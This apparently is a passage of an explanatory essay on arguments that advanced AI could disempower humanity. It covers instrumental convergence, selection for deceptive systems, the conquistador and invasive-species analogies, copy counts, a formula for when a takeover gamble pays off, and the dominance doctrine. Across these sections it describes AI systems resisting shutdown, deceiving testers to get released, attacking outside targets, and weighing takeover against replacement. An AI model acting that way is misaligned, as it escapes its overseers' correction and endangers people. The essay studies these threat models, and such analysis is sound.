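Musket owners, however, could control their weapons. If people can't make advanced AI systems reliably follow their wishes, they can't rely on similar systems for protection. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest if useful AI can remain a tool under human direction, but weaker if the most capable systems have to act on their own and human supervisors can't keep up with them.

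### AI and AI research in 2026

The next premise is that AI will surpass humans in the abilities that matter. AI Impacts warns that "cognitive abilities" is a very broad term. A pocket calculator, for example, is better at arithmetic than any human but has no power over people. Carlsmith therefore focuses on abilities that give people power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, persuasion, and military or political strategy.

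Research on AI is especially important because systems that could do it well might help build their own more capable successors. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise that work. Anthropic used its own models to rate Claude's contribution, so the figure needs an independent check.

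The same company's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a document about the model's abilities and risks, finds no sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI. The two findings are compatible. If Claude took over tasks that made up 26% of the working time on a project and finished them instantly, the other 74% would still take as long as before, so the project would run 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. To double the pace, people would also have to do the remaining work about one and a half times as fast.

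Real research doesn't divide so neatly, and Claude may help with tasks it doesn't lead. But the calculation shows why automating a quarter of the work might have only a modest effect. The slowest remaining tasks, such as deciding what to study or waiting for a large training run, limit the pace.

The share grew so much in about half a year that it's hard to dismiss the possibility that AI systems are better researchers than people, but this evidence doesn't establish it. The second species argument is about future systems, so the shortcomings of today's systems can't refute it, though they may affect how much time people have to prepare.

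### Why a capable system might seek power

A system could be far more capable than humans and still not want to control them. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* points out that two equally intelligent beings can have completely different aims, or none at all. Humans and gorillas both evolved by natural selection, which tends to produce creatures that compete for food, territory and mates. An AI has a different origin, so we can't assume it would have the same desires.

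Ngo accepts part of this objection. He thinks human success came from a relentless drive to survive as well as from intelligence, and admits that his own arguments about AI goals may rely too much on human psychology. He also says it's unclear how else to reason about generally intelligent systems, since humans are the only example we have.

An AI might seek power even without evolutionary pressure to do so, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more money, information and influence. Almost every goal also requires the system to stay switched on, so an AI whose only goal was to cure a disease might resist being shut down before it had finished. Researchers call this *instrumental convergence*, because very different final goals make the same intermediate steps useful.

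Carlsmith explains that this would make AI unlike other dangerous technologies, because a power-seeking AI would try to undermine attempts to stop it. Radiation from a damaged nuclear plant spreads, but it doesn't try to spread or work out how to defeat the people cleaning it up.

An AI could have a reason to seek power and still not act on it. Most people who need money don't rob banks, because they care about other things or expect to be caught. Whether an AI would seize power depends on how broad its goals are, how far ahead it plans, what it refuses to do and what opportunities it has. The people who build it can influence all of these. In his 2024 essay, Carlsmith compares advanced AI with aliens on their way to Earth, but notes that "we get to build the aliens" in this case.

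Humans are building AI, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution. This is probably the most important difference between our position and that of chimpanzees. It is reassuring only to the extent that developers can control what they build.

### Whether competition selects for selfish systems

Hendrycks thinks developers will have less control than they expect, because AI systems will themselves evolve by natural selection. Biology isn't necessary for this. He uses three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin formulated:

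- **Variation.** Individuals differ from one another, as AI systems built for different companies and purposes already do.
- **Retention.** Later versions resemble earlier ones. Developers reuse successful designs, data and code, so new systems inherit much from old ones.
- **Differential fitness.** Some variants spread faster than others. Companies copy the systems that sell and drop the ones that don't.

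Hendrycks calls a system "selfish" if it behaves in ways that help it spread but harm other people. It needn't have selfish feelings. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, while a rival tells its AI not to get caught. The rival's system has more options and may earn more, so other companies copy it. Similarly, a company will probably keep an AI that would be expensive to remove from its daily operations and replace one that is easy to switch off. Over time, the systems in use might become more deceptive and harder to remove, even if nobody wanted this.

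Boudry and Friederich agree that AI development can meet Lewontin's three conditions, but dog breeding meets them too. Breeders choose which dogs reproduce, and they have mostly chosen gentle, obedient ones. People may put down an aggressive dog or keep it from breeding, so aggression is a disadvantage. Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction, and by that standard AI systems are still domesticated. GPT-5 exists because people at OpenAI decided to build it, not because GPT-4 produced it by competing with other models in the wild.

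This argument doesn't show that AI is safe, as Boudry and Friederich themselves stress. Some breeders want fierce dogs, and an army might want lethal AI. Domestication can also be incomplete. After thousands of years of breeding, dogs still sometimes bite and cattle still struggle when people try to kill them, according to Human Progress.

The disagreement is partly about which of two kinds of selection is stronger. For example, suppose that 1% of AI systems are willing to deceive people, and that this makes companies copy them 10% more often in each generation of products.

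1. At the start, there is one deceptive system for every 99 honest ones.
2. After *n* generations without any checks, the ratio of deceptive to honest systems is 1.1ⁿ/99. The two kinds are equally common when 1.1ⁿ equals 99, which takes about 48 generations.
3. Now suppose that developers detect and withdraw a fraction *d* of the deceptive systems in each generation. The ratio is then multiplied each time by 1.1 × (1 − d).
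4. Deceptive systems become rarer if this is below 1, which requires *d* to be greater than about 9%.

The problem shrinks if developers catch 20% of the deceptive systems, but catching only 5% just delays deception's takeover from 48 generations to about 104. Developers have to catch more when deception brings a bigger advantage. With a 50% advantage, they would have to catch a third.

All these numbers are invented, but they show where the two sides differ. Boudry and Friederich expect customers, regulators and developers to remove dangerous systems faster than competition spreads them. Hendrycks expects competition to weaken those checks. He points out that developers already accepted less transparency in return for better performance when they moved from systems with rules people could read to deep learning, in which a system learns from data in ways even its makers don't fully understand.

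Boudry and Friederich reply that competition has made other dangerous technologies safer. Airlines compete partly on safety because passengers avoid companies whose planes crash. Nuclear power has also become very safe, contrary to early predictions that rival companies would cut corners. Strict rules and legal liability helped in both industries.

One weakness of the aviation comparison is that an airline's customers are on the plane, so they have a strong reason to care whether it crashes. When a company's AI deceives people outside the company, however, the customer may benefit while others are harmed. This is more like pollution, which markets don't reduce without rules. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft or reactors because it has many uses and its workings are opaque. They add that breeders managed for centuries without understanding genes, though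 crops sometimes turned poisonous unexpectedly.

Deception also complicates domestication. A dog can't work out what its breeder wants and pretend to have it, but an AI might behave well during tests to get released. Boudry and Friederich reply that such a system would already have to be selfish, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. That is a fair answer to Hendrycks, but it is less helpful to someone worried about AI generally, because flawed training might produce bad goals in a single generation.

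AI systems have already done harmful things that nobody had bred them to do. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that AI agents undergoing a security test had attacked an outside company. The incident shows that developers can fail to control what their systems do even when they control which systems they build and release. It doesn't support the claim that generations of competition produce selfishness.

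### When a domesticated species escapes

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that if AI systems began to copy themselves without human supervision and compete for computing power and money, natural selection could favour those that were best at surviving and hardest to remove. Such systems would have "gone feral", like domestic animals that escape and breed in the wild. They consider this a grave danger, and conclude that people must always keep control of when AI systems reproduce.

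The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues compare advanced AI with an invasive species. This is in some ways a better comparison than the gorilla problem, because people often introduce invasive species on purpose. In 1935, Australian officials released cane toads in Queensland to eat beetles that were damaging sugar cane. The toads did little to control the beetles, but they spread across northern Australia and poisoned many of the native predators that tried to eat them. Although humans had chosen to release the toads and were far more intelligent than them, they couldn't reverse the spread.

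An invader can displace other animals without being cleverer than they are. Brown tree snakes reached Guam around the end of the Second World War, probably in military cargo. They wiped out most of the island's native forest birds, which had evolved without such a predator. An AI might similarly do great harm through speed, numbers or an unfamiliar way of operating, even if it didn't surpass people at everything.

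Most introduced species, however, fail to establish themselves or do little damage. Escaped AI systems would also depend on computers and electricity, which people could cut off, whereas the toads found their own food. That protection would weaken if copies spread to computers in many countries, or if shutting those computers down would also stop hospitals and banks from working. It would weaken further if AI systems ran the power stations and chip factories themselves.

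Boudry and Friederich think highly intelligent AIs outside human control might plan their own development, as people now plan the breeding of crops. They see no reason why such systems would leave their future to natural selection. Planned development would remove one source of selfishness, but people would then depend on whatever goals guided the systems' plans.

### Mutualism and indifference

Species can also benefit each other, which biologists call mutualism. Bees collect food from flowers and carry pollen between them, and neither has to care about the other. People and AI systems might have a similar relationship if each could do something the other needed.

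Hendrycks expects cooperation between humans and AI to last only as long as humans have something to offer. People cooperate with other people because they expect something back, but they rarely cooperate with ravens. Once AI systems could do everything more cheaply for each other, they might gain little from dealing with us. He adds that we are much more closely related to cows than to any AI, and that we wouldn't want AIs to treat us as we treat cows.

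An AI could also be kind to people without needing them. Humans once killed whales and wolves but increasingly protect them, partly because many people now think animals matter. Some philosophers hope that more intelligent beings would discover moral truths as they discover mathematical ones. Hendrycks answers that we could rely on this only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and AIs would act on them. A machine convinced that it should maximise pleasure might decide that machines could get more pleasure from the world's resources than we do.

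Carlsmith regrets that discussions of AI so often treat it only as a tool or a competitor. He describes the filmmaker Craig Foster, who visited a wild octopus every day until she trusted him, and suggests that people should approach new kinds of minds with some of the same gentleness. But treating another being well doesn't ensure that it will do the same, as his second example shows. Timothy Treadwell loved grizzly bears and lived among them for thirteen summers until one killed him and his girlfriend. The film director Werner Herzog looked at the bears' faces and saw a half-bored interest in food and no kinship.

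Indifference may be a more realistic danger than hatred. Hunters didn't need to hate mammoths to wipe them out, and farmers who clear a forest usually have nothing against the birds that live there. An AI with no interest in humans might harm them by using land, energy or water that they need.

But a stronger species that is indifferent to a weaker one can also leave it alone. Many animals have survived in deserts, deep water and high mountains because people had little use for those places. Humans live almost everywhere and use a large share of the world's resources, so a rapidly expanding AI could hardly avoid affecting us. An AI with smaller goals might affect us very little. The size of an AI's goals therefore matters as well as their content, and Ngo is least confident about the premise concerning their size.

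### Working horses

Humans could also lose their position without any AI attacking them. Around 1915, the United States had roughly 26 million horses and mules. By 1960 it had about three million, because tractors, cars and lorries had taken over their work. Owners bred fewer animals and sold many of the old ones for slaughter.

Tractors left horses as strong and skilful as before but made their work worth less. Suppose a horse cost one dollar a day to feed and house, and its work was worth two dollars. Once tractors made ploughing cheaper, the same work might have been worth only 80 cents, so the owner would have lost 20 cents a day by keeping the horse.

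Economists often point out that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, since each can concentrate on what it does relatively well. The horse example is consistent with this, because the horse's work still had some value. But a worker can gain from trade and still earn too little to live on. If machines could do nearly all human work at very low cost, wages might fall below what people need to survive.

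*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, extends this concern from jobs to whole societies. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests partly because they need people to take part:

1. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and cultures need people to create and pass on ideas.
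2. This dependence gives people influence. Workers can strike, taxpayers can resist, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd.
3. As AI takes over these roles, companies and governments will have less need to treat people well, and competition will punish those that keep using slower, more expensive humans.
4. Losses in one area can cause losses in another. Companies that no longer need workers might use their wealth to change the law, for example, and the new law could speed up automation.

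This outcome could come about without anyone intending it or any AI rebelling. Each decision to replace a person with AI might be sensible for whoever makes it. By the time people realised how little influence they had left, they might be unable to regain what they had lost.

The history of empires gives this argument some support. British rule in India depended on Indian cooperation, but a ruler with AI clerks, police and soldiers would not need it. However, being needed gives people power only if they can refuse to cooperate. Spanish rulers in Peru needed Indigenous workers, who mostly could not refuse.

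The obvious reply to the comparison with horses is that humans, unlike horses, can own the machines that would replace them, vote and write laws. People who owned shares in AI companies could live on the profits even if nobody wanted their labour. Governments could tax those profits and pay everyone an income. Voters could also require that humans make certain decisions, such as those of judges or military commanders, even if machines were cheaper.

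This reply shows that we won't inevitably share the horses' fate, but whether we avoid it depends on who owns what and who enforces the rules. Many people own almost nothing besides their ability to work. A right to vote or own property also gives little protection if those in power can ignore it, as the Moriori found in the colonial land court.

Countries that depend on oil revenue are a rough comparison. Their governments can fund themselves without taxing most citizens, and political scientists have long argued that this makes rulers less accountable. Norway was able to put much of its oil revenue into a public fund because it was already a stable democracy, with citizens in control of their government, when it found oil. People who want a similar outcome from AI would have to secure their share of the wealth while companies and governments still need their work.

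## The argument that AI could give a small force control over a large one

The second species argument is about AI that is much more capable than people. Kokotajlo uses the example of the conquistadors to argue that an AI might take over with only a moderate advantage and almost none of the world's resources.

In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a June 2020 talk, Kokotajlo offers Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque as counterexamples to a common view of what an AI would need to take over the world. A dangerous AI would probably first appear in a laboratory, with little money and no army, so on this view it could take over only if its intelligence or technology made it stronger than the rest of the world combined. One version of the argument is that China is far more capable than any single person but can't conquer the world, so an AI would have to be more capable than China.

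### Four lessons from the conquistadors

Kokotajlo's essay for AI Impacts, published that February, concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer a large region quickly despite four handicaps:

1. It has a tiny fraction of the region's resources and power.
2. Its technology, strategy and diplomacy are better than its opponents', but not much better.
3. It knows very little about the region when it starts.
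4. Its members are fighting among themselves.

Kokotajlo doesn't think equipment alone explains the conquests. If Cortés had given his weapons to 500 local warriors, trained them and gone home, Kokotajlo doubts they would have conquered Mexico, even though they knew the country better. He guesses that the Spaniards' other advantage was skill in strategy and diplomacy, which they had gained from earlier conquests. If so, an AI might need only as large an advantage in these skills over its opponents as Cortés had over his.

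The first lesson is overstated. According to the essay, the conquerors more or less succeeded without support from home, but ships kept bringing Cortés men and supplies after he fled Tenochtitlan. His small force could draw on a much larger society.

The second lesson is better supported, at least for weapons. Kokotajlo says in the talk that many Spaniards swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. Horses, steel and disciplined formations were arguably still a huge lead, since even a Roman army would have had a similar advantage in Mexico. But 300 Spaniards with all these advantages only managed a stalemate at Tlaxcala. Their lead kept them alive until they found allies, but Kokotajlo's conclusion requires it to have done more than that.

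Cortés started with little information but learned quickly, partly from allies and from Malintzin, the Indigenous woman who interpreted for him. The lesson that a small force can overcome early ignorance matters less for AI than it did in 2020, because developers now train their systems on much of what people have written.

The conquerors also fought each other. Cortés had to defeat Narváez's men, who had been sent to arrest him, and Pizarro's side fought a civil war. Kokotajlo infers that AI systems might take over while competing fiercely with each other. But the Spaniards could change leaders and stay on the same side, as Narváez's men did when they joined Cortés, whereas AI systems built by rival companies might have no common side.

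### Conquest as a way of winning followers

In the talk, Kokotajlo describes military takeover as a "diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". A conqueror does this by beating rivals and becoming a better *Schelling point* than they are, meaning a choice people settle on because they expect everyone else to. The conqueror can start with a small force because each victory brings allies for the next fight.

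A small force can grow quickly by recruiting the soldiers it defeats. If a force of 500 beats an army twice its size and half of the beaten soldiers join it, the force doubles to 1,000, ignoring casualties.

1. The 500 defeat 1,000 and gain 500 recruits. If we ignore casualties, every victory doubles the force.
2. After seven victories, it has 500 × 2⁷ = 64,000 soldiers and can take on an army of 128,000.
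3. If only a tenth of the beaten soldiers join, each victory adds just 20%. The force then needs 26 victories to pass 50,000.

A small force with a 90% chance of winning each battle wins seven in a row 48% of the time, but 26 in a row only 6% of the time. Its prospects depend heavily on whether other people want to join it.

This model fits Mexico better than the essay's picture of a tiny force beating an empire. By the essay's own figures, Cortés's small force fought in the final siege alongside 80,000 to 200,000 native warriors, against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors.

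Other people in the published discussion of Kokotajlo's talk added two complications. Native groups, like the Spaniards, were looking for allies against their strongest neighbours, and the conquerors left most native power structures in place at first. The Spaniards ruled through local nobles and took over existing systems of tribute and forced labour. This made conquest easier, because they didn't have to build a government, but it also made their early control shallow.

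Kokotajlo describes a similar scenario for AI. A war might be fought between people with AI advisers and people without them, and the advisers could end up as the real rulers of the winning side. The institutions that run the world would then continue under different decision-makers.

One participant in the discussion objected that if every conquest makes the next one easier, someone should have conquered the whole world by now. Another replied that having money also makes it easier to get more, yet nobody owns all of it. Large empires face longer distances and more languages, and their people have less reason to stay united once their enemies are weak and far away. These limits might be weaker for AI systems, which can send messages around the world almost instantly, but it is much less certain whether many copies of a system would stay united.

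### Disease and the failed expeditions

Some of the essay's first readers, including Matthew Barnett, objected that it had almost ignored disease. Barnett argued that epidemics were the main reason the American empires fell, so an AI without the help of a plague couldn't be expected to match the Europeans' success. He also pointed out that Europeans took much longer to conquer Africa, where people already had immunity to European diseases.

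Kokotajlo first accepted part of this and added a caveat to the essay, limiting its conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption". After reading what he calls "three giant history books", he withdrew the caveat. His main defence was that Cortés landed with about a thousandth as many troops as Tenochtitlan had, so even an epidemic that killed 90% of the city's troops would have left him outnumbered a hundred to one. Barnett replied that a society that loses nine-tenths of its people keeps less than a tenth of its strength, because its chain of command collapses.

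The evidence from Mexico favours Kokotajlo on timing. Smallpox arrived after Cortés had allied with Tlaxcala, and it killed his allies as well as his enemies. Hassig also estimates deaths in the first year at about 40%, not 90%. But the epidemic killed the Aztec ruler at a critical moment, and in Peru an earlier epidemic may have set off the civil war that Pizarro exploited. Kokotajlo was therefore too quick to drop the caveat about disease altogether. A better caveat would be that small forces need divided opponents, whether the cause is disease or something else. This restricts the argument less than it seems to, since most large societies have internal enemies.

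Kokotajlo has also changed his position on failures. In his essay for AI Impacts, he denied that the conquistadors had many failed attempts and a few successes. When someone at the talk asked about failures, he guessed that half a dozen to a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or something similar. That guess is much closer to the record of Narváez, de Soto and the others.

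He adds that there was no third American empire for them to conquer. This is true, but the lack of an empire is also part of why they failed, since a central ruler made a region easier to conquer. Humanity is more like Florida than Peru in this respect, because no single ruler could surrender for all of it.

### Hundreds of millions of copies

In the Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that AI systems might not be a small force for long.

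Training an AI system takes far more computation than running it. Karnofsky imagines a system that can do anything a person could do remotely from a computer. He estimates that the computing power used to train it could afterwards run several hundred million copies for about a year each. Round numbers of the right size show how:

1. Suppose that training takes 10³⁰ basic operations, and that one copy needs 10¹⁴ operations a second to work at a human pace.
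2. A year has about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, so one copy uses about 3.2 × 10²¹ operations a year.
3. Dividing the training total by this gives about 310 million copies for a year.

That is more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could also earn money to rent more computers, which might take their number into the billions. No copy would have to be smarter than a capable person.

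The estimate depends heavily on assumptions about a system that Karnofsky dates to around 2036. If each copy needed 100 times as much computation to do a person's work, the total would fall to about 3 million. Owners would also use some of their computers for other work, such as training the next system.

The number of AI copies matters here only if they act together. Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument that they do, and sets aside why. He uses the same assumption to answer people who expect a balance of power among companies and governments that all have AI, saying the balance wouldn't help if AI systems on every side cooperated against humans. That is true, but his answer then depends on whether systems with different owners and training would cooperate. Cortés and his allies show that parties with different aims can do so for a while, though decades of war with the Aztecs had given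 the Tlaxcalans a reason to join him.

### Miller's catalogue of precedents

The economist James Miller collects many more cases in *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, which he wrote with extensive help from AI. His section on unequal power includes Cortés, Pizarro and the Portuguese, as well as the Norman conquest of England, the British colonisation of Australia, and leaders such as Napoleon.

The catalogue shows that small or outnumbered groups have taken power in many settings. It can't show how often they succeed, because Miller chose cases that fit the pattern. This is selection on the outcome again, and adding more victories wouldn't correct it. Several of his examples also ended badly for the stronger party. A coalition eventually defeated Napoleon, and Alexander's successors spent generations trying to stabilise what he had conquered.

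In the most useful cases in the catalogue, people let the stronger party in. In 1644, after rebels had captured Beijing, the Ming general Wu Sangui opened a pass in the Great Wall to the Manchus, who helped him defeat the rebels and then took China for themselves. The British East India Company arrived in India as a trading firm, gradually acquired an army and the right to collect taxes, and came to govern much of the country.

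Miller expects people might similarly bring in AI to deal with an emergency, or to manage trade and finance, and later find they can't remove it. This is closer to how people use AI than an invasion from across the sea is. But in both historical cases the outsiders had their own soldiers, which AI systems don't have unless people give them control of some.

### When takeover is a gamble

Carlsmith is less convinced than Kokotajlo that a moderate advantage would be enough. In his 2021 report, he estimated a 40% chance that AI systems that had already escaped human control and done more than a trillion dollars of damage would go on to disempower humanity permanently. Kokotajlo thinks that figure is too low and cites the conquistadors as a reason.

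Carlsmith has since argued that many warnings about AI assume takeover would be very easy. An AI that was almost certain to succeed by any of several routes would have little reason to hold back if it wanted anything a takeover could give it. If success is uncertain, the AI has to weigh how bad failure would be and what it could get by cooperating. It might also refuse to do some of what a takeover would require.

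This comparison can be written as a formula. Let *p* be the chance of success, *S* the value of success to the AI, *F* the value of a failed attempt and *B* the value of its best peaceful alternative. A takeover attempt is worthwhile for the AI only if

pS + (1 − p)F > B

which means that *p* must be greater than (B − F)/(S − F). If success is worth 100, failure 0 and the peaceful alternative 60, the AI needs more than a 60% chance of success. Raising the peaceful alternative to 90 raises the threshold to 90%. If the AI dislikes the methods it would have to use, so that success is worth only 75 to it, the threshold is 60/75, or 80%.

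The formula also helps explain why Cortés took such risks. The peaceful alternative was worth very little to him. He had defied the governor of Cuba and could have been imprisoned if he went home, and another Spaniard might have conquered Mexico first. An AI that expects its developers to replace it with a system that has different goals could be in a similar position, and might also gamble on poor odds.

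A moderate advantage can therefore be dangerous without being enough to win. But when an AI has only a moderate advantage, people can lower its chance of success or give it a better alternative to taking over. Neither would help much against a system that could take over easily. Carlsmith adds that people could use these weaker systems to improve safety before much stronger ones arrive.

### Ownership and warning

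AI systems begin inside institutions that own the computers they run on. Cortés also began as a subordinate, but he had ships and armed men hundreds of miles from the governor who wanted to stop him. An AI's developers can record what it does, restrict what it can access and switch it off. These controls can fail, but the Aztecs had no comparable controls over Cortés.

Owning an AI system protects people less as they come to depend on it. Miller's modern example is Sam Altman, whom OpenAI's board removed as chief executive in November 2023. More than 90% of the staff threatened to resign, and he was back within five days. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, but using it would have done the company too much damage. Switching off an AI that ran a country's payments or hospitals could be even harder.

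People have also been discussing AI takeover for decades, whereas the Aztecs knew almost nothing about Spain. Japan is a better comparison because it had some warning. It had followed events abroad through Dutch and Chinese traders, and the Dutch told its government about Perry's expedition before his ships arrived. The government still gave in to his demands the next year, but Japan had enough time and information to keep its independence and rearm.

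A warning is useful only if people agree on how to respond. Moctezuma watched the Spaniards for months and still let them into his capital, because a costly battle might have encouraged his own subjects to revolt. Governments and companies today may likewise see a danger from AI and accept it because they worry more about their rivals.

### What a four-month lead is worth

Rivals can now copy advances in AI quickly. Researchers can measure this by comparing closed models, which a company keeps on its own computers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that, as of May 2026, the best open models had been about four months behind the best closed ones since January. Epoch AI puts the gap at 8 points on its index of general ability, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. It earlier estimated the gap at three months and 7 points, so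 the gap hasn't obviously been closing.

The lag of open models varies by task. They trailed by about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. But the industry analysts Cloutier, Kan and colleagues think the newest open models can do many of the coding and agent tasks that drove the rapid growth of Anthropic's revenue (*Are Open Models Catching Up?*, 2026).

These comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test. If a company uses a better model internally for several months before releasing it, its real lead is longer than they show. Anyone can download an open model, but running it millions of times takes data centres that few organisations own, whereas a musket was useful to any warrior with powder and shot.

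A lead of four months seems small compared with the decades Japan needed to catch up with the industrial powers. How much it is worth depends on how much progress happens in that time. If AI research became ten times as fast, four months would contain as much progress as 40 months do now. Copying might speed up too:

| Speed of progress | Speed of copying | Length of lag | Progress during the lag, at today's pace |
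|---|---|---|---|
| As now | As now | 4 months | 4 months |
| 10 times faster | As now | 4 months | 40 months |
| 10 times faster | 3 times faster | 1.3 months | 13 months |
| 10 times faster | 10 times faster | 12 days | 4 months |

Kokotajlo expects something like the second row. Leaks, spying and taking rivals' products apart are human activities, so he thinks they would continue at roughly a human pace while the leader's AI systems worked much faster. Tom Davidson, who studies AI at the research organisation Forethought, replies that followers would have AI too, and that copying something should be easier than inventing it.

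Kokotajlo and Davidson are partly imagining different scenarios. If the follower has good AI of its own, or can buy access to the leader's, copying should speed up considerably. Kokotajlo's scenario is more plausible if the leader keeps its best systems to itself. Today's market is closer to Davidson's scenario, because AI companies earn money by selling access to strong models.

### The dominance doctrine

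The closest parallel to the colonial conquests may be a state or company with advanced AI facing others without it. People would be on both sides, as they were in Mexico, and the parallel would not depend on the AI having aims of its own.

Bostrom calls a lead large enough for its holder to take complete control of the world a *decisive strategic advantage*. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, use the name "dominance doctrine" for the belief that the first to build sufficiently advanced AI will get one. The reasoning has three steps:

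1. AI takes over most AI research, so the leader's systems improve faster than anyone else's and a small lead keeps growing.
2. The leader uses these systems to develop military technology that others can't match.
3. The leader can then defeat its rivals at little cost, or threaten them until they give up their own AI programmes.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has written that a lead of only months could be decisive. Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors say that if only one country had superintelligence, it might overwhelm its rivals much as the conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs. The comparison is weaker than they intend, because the Aztecs came close to destroying Cortés's army. The Battle of Omdurman would be a better example of an overwhelming military lead.

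According to Amadori and colleagues, some people who hold this view hope that a coalition of democracies would use its lead mainly to negotiate. It could offer rivals a share of the benefits if they agreed not to build dangerous systems. But a democracy that won might not stay democratic, because whoever controlled its AI could ignore courts, voters and perhaps the army.

The first step is the least certain. AI might speed up research, but shortages of chips, electricity or time for experiments could still hold everyone back. The third step also needs a leader willing to act. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it neither conquered the Soviet Union nor stopped it from building a bomb. A monopoly on a powerful weapon can therefore end before its owner turns it into lasting control. But America had few bombs at first and was tired of war, so the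 case doesn't show that a larger lead would be harmless.

It is also unclear who would lead. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that about 37% of the world's top AI researchers work for Chinese organisations and 32% for American ones. China also receives nearly 70% of AI patents, though the number of patents is a poor measure of their importance.

### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

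A country might also come to dominate others without fighting. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, when industrialising countries began to grow much faster than the rest. It describes technology exports as one route to American "AI dominance". But a country can have a large share of the market without dominating other countries.

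Davidson considers a much more extreme divergence in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Countries' economies have recently grown at a roughly constant rate. If two countries both grow by 3% a year, the one that starts twice as large stays twice as large. But if AI and robots can do nearly all work, a country can use its output to build more workers, which produce more output. The growth rate itself may then rise as the economy gets bigger. In Davidson's simplest model, output after *t* years is

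Y = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

where *Y*₀ is output at the start and *k* sets the pace. With *k* at 0.01, a country that begins twice as large as another pulls away from it:

| Year | Larger country | Smaller country | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 25 | 4 | 1.3 | 3 |
| 40 | 10 | 1.7 | 6 |
| 49 | 100 | 2.0 | 51 |

The formula gives infinite output in year 50, so it must stop applying before then. Davidson also acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth this much. He then considers four objections.

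Countries that trade freely grow more like one large economy. The United States has about 25% of world output, so the countries with the other 75% could form a bloc and outgrow it. To outgrow such a bloc alone, a country would need more than half of world output. The United States and its allies together already have that much. Davidson thinks an early lead in AI could give it to a single country, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. America's share can't rise eightfold from 25%, but if the ratio of its output to everyone else's did, from 1:3 to 8:3, it would have about 73% of world output.

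No country is self-sufficient, and the supply chain for advanced chips runs through several countries, so cutting off trade would be expensive for everyone. Davidson replies that a country growing extremely fast might accept a short-term loss in return for lasting dominance, or might separate its economy gradually.

Davidson is most convinced by the objection that other countries would copy the leader's technology. Japan and China grew quickly in the twentieth century partly by adopting technology that others had invented. American AI companies would also want to sell their services to foreign firms, because most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. If German factories used American AI to learn how to build advanced robots, those robots would be in Germany. Preventing this would take a huge government effort and make Americans poorer in the short run. Davidson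 thinks such an effort would be most likely if a small group seized power, or if a bloc of democracies tried to outgrow authoritarian countries.

If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Partners who foresee this might refuse to set the precedent. Davidson doubts that this concern would stop a single country, whose government could prevent part of it from breaking away, or a bloc with a strong common ideology.

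Forethought deliberately leaves out the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader, which is a large omission. Four European powers acted together against Egypt's ruler in 1840, and several of today's powers have nuclear weapons. They might not let one country leave them behind, especially if they expected to be helpless later.

A company would have an even harder time, because it would need to keep a monopoly on the best AI while it acquired more factories, machines and other physical capital than everyone else combined. Davidson estimates that the world has about $400 trillion of this capital. A company that started with $1 trillion and doubled it every month would have $512 trillion after nine months. But he expects physical capital to double about once a year soon after AI can do all human work, and at that rate the company would have only about $1.7 trillion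 by then. He considers success unlikely, but less far-fetched than it sounds because AI might find ways to build much faster.

All these routes to dominance assume that the leader can control its AI. Tlaxcala made a similar assumption about Cortés, and their joint victory left it under the rule of his king. A government that relied on AI it couldn't control might win its contest with other governments and still lose power to the AI.
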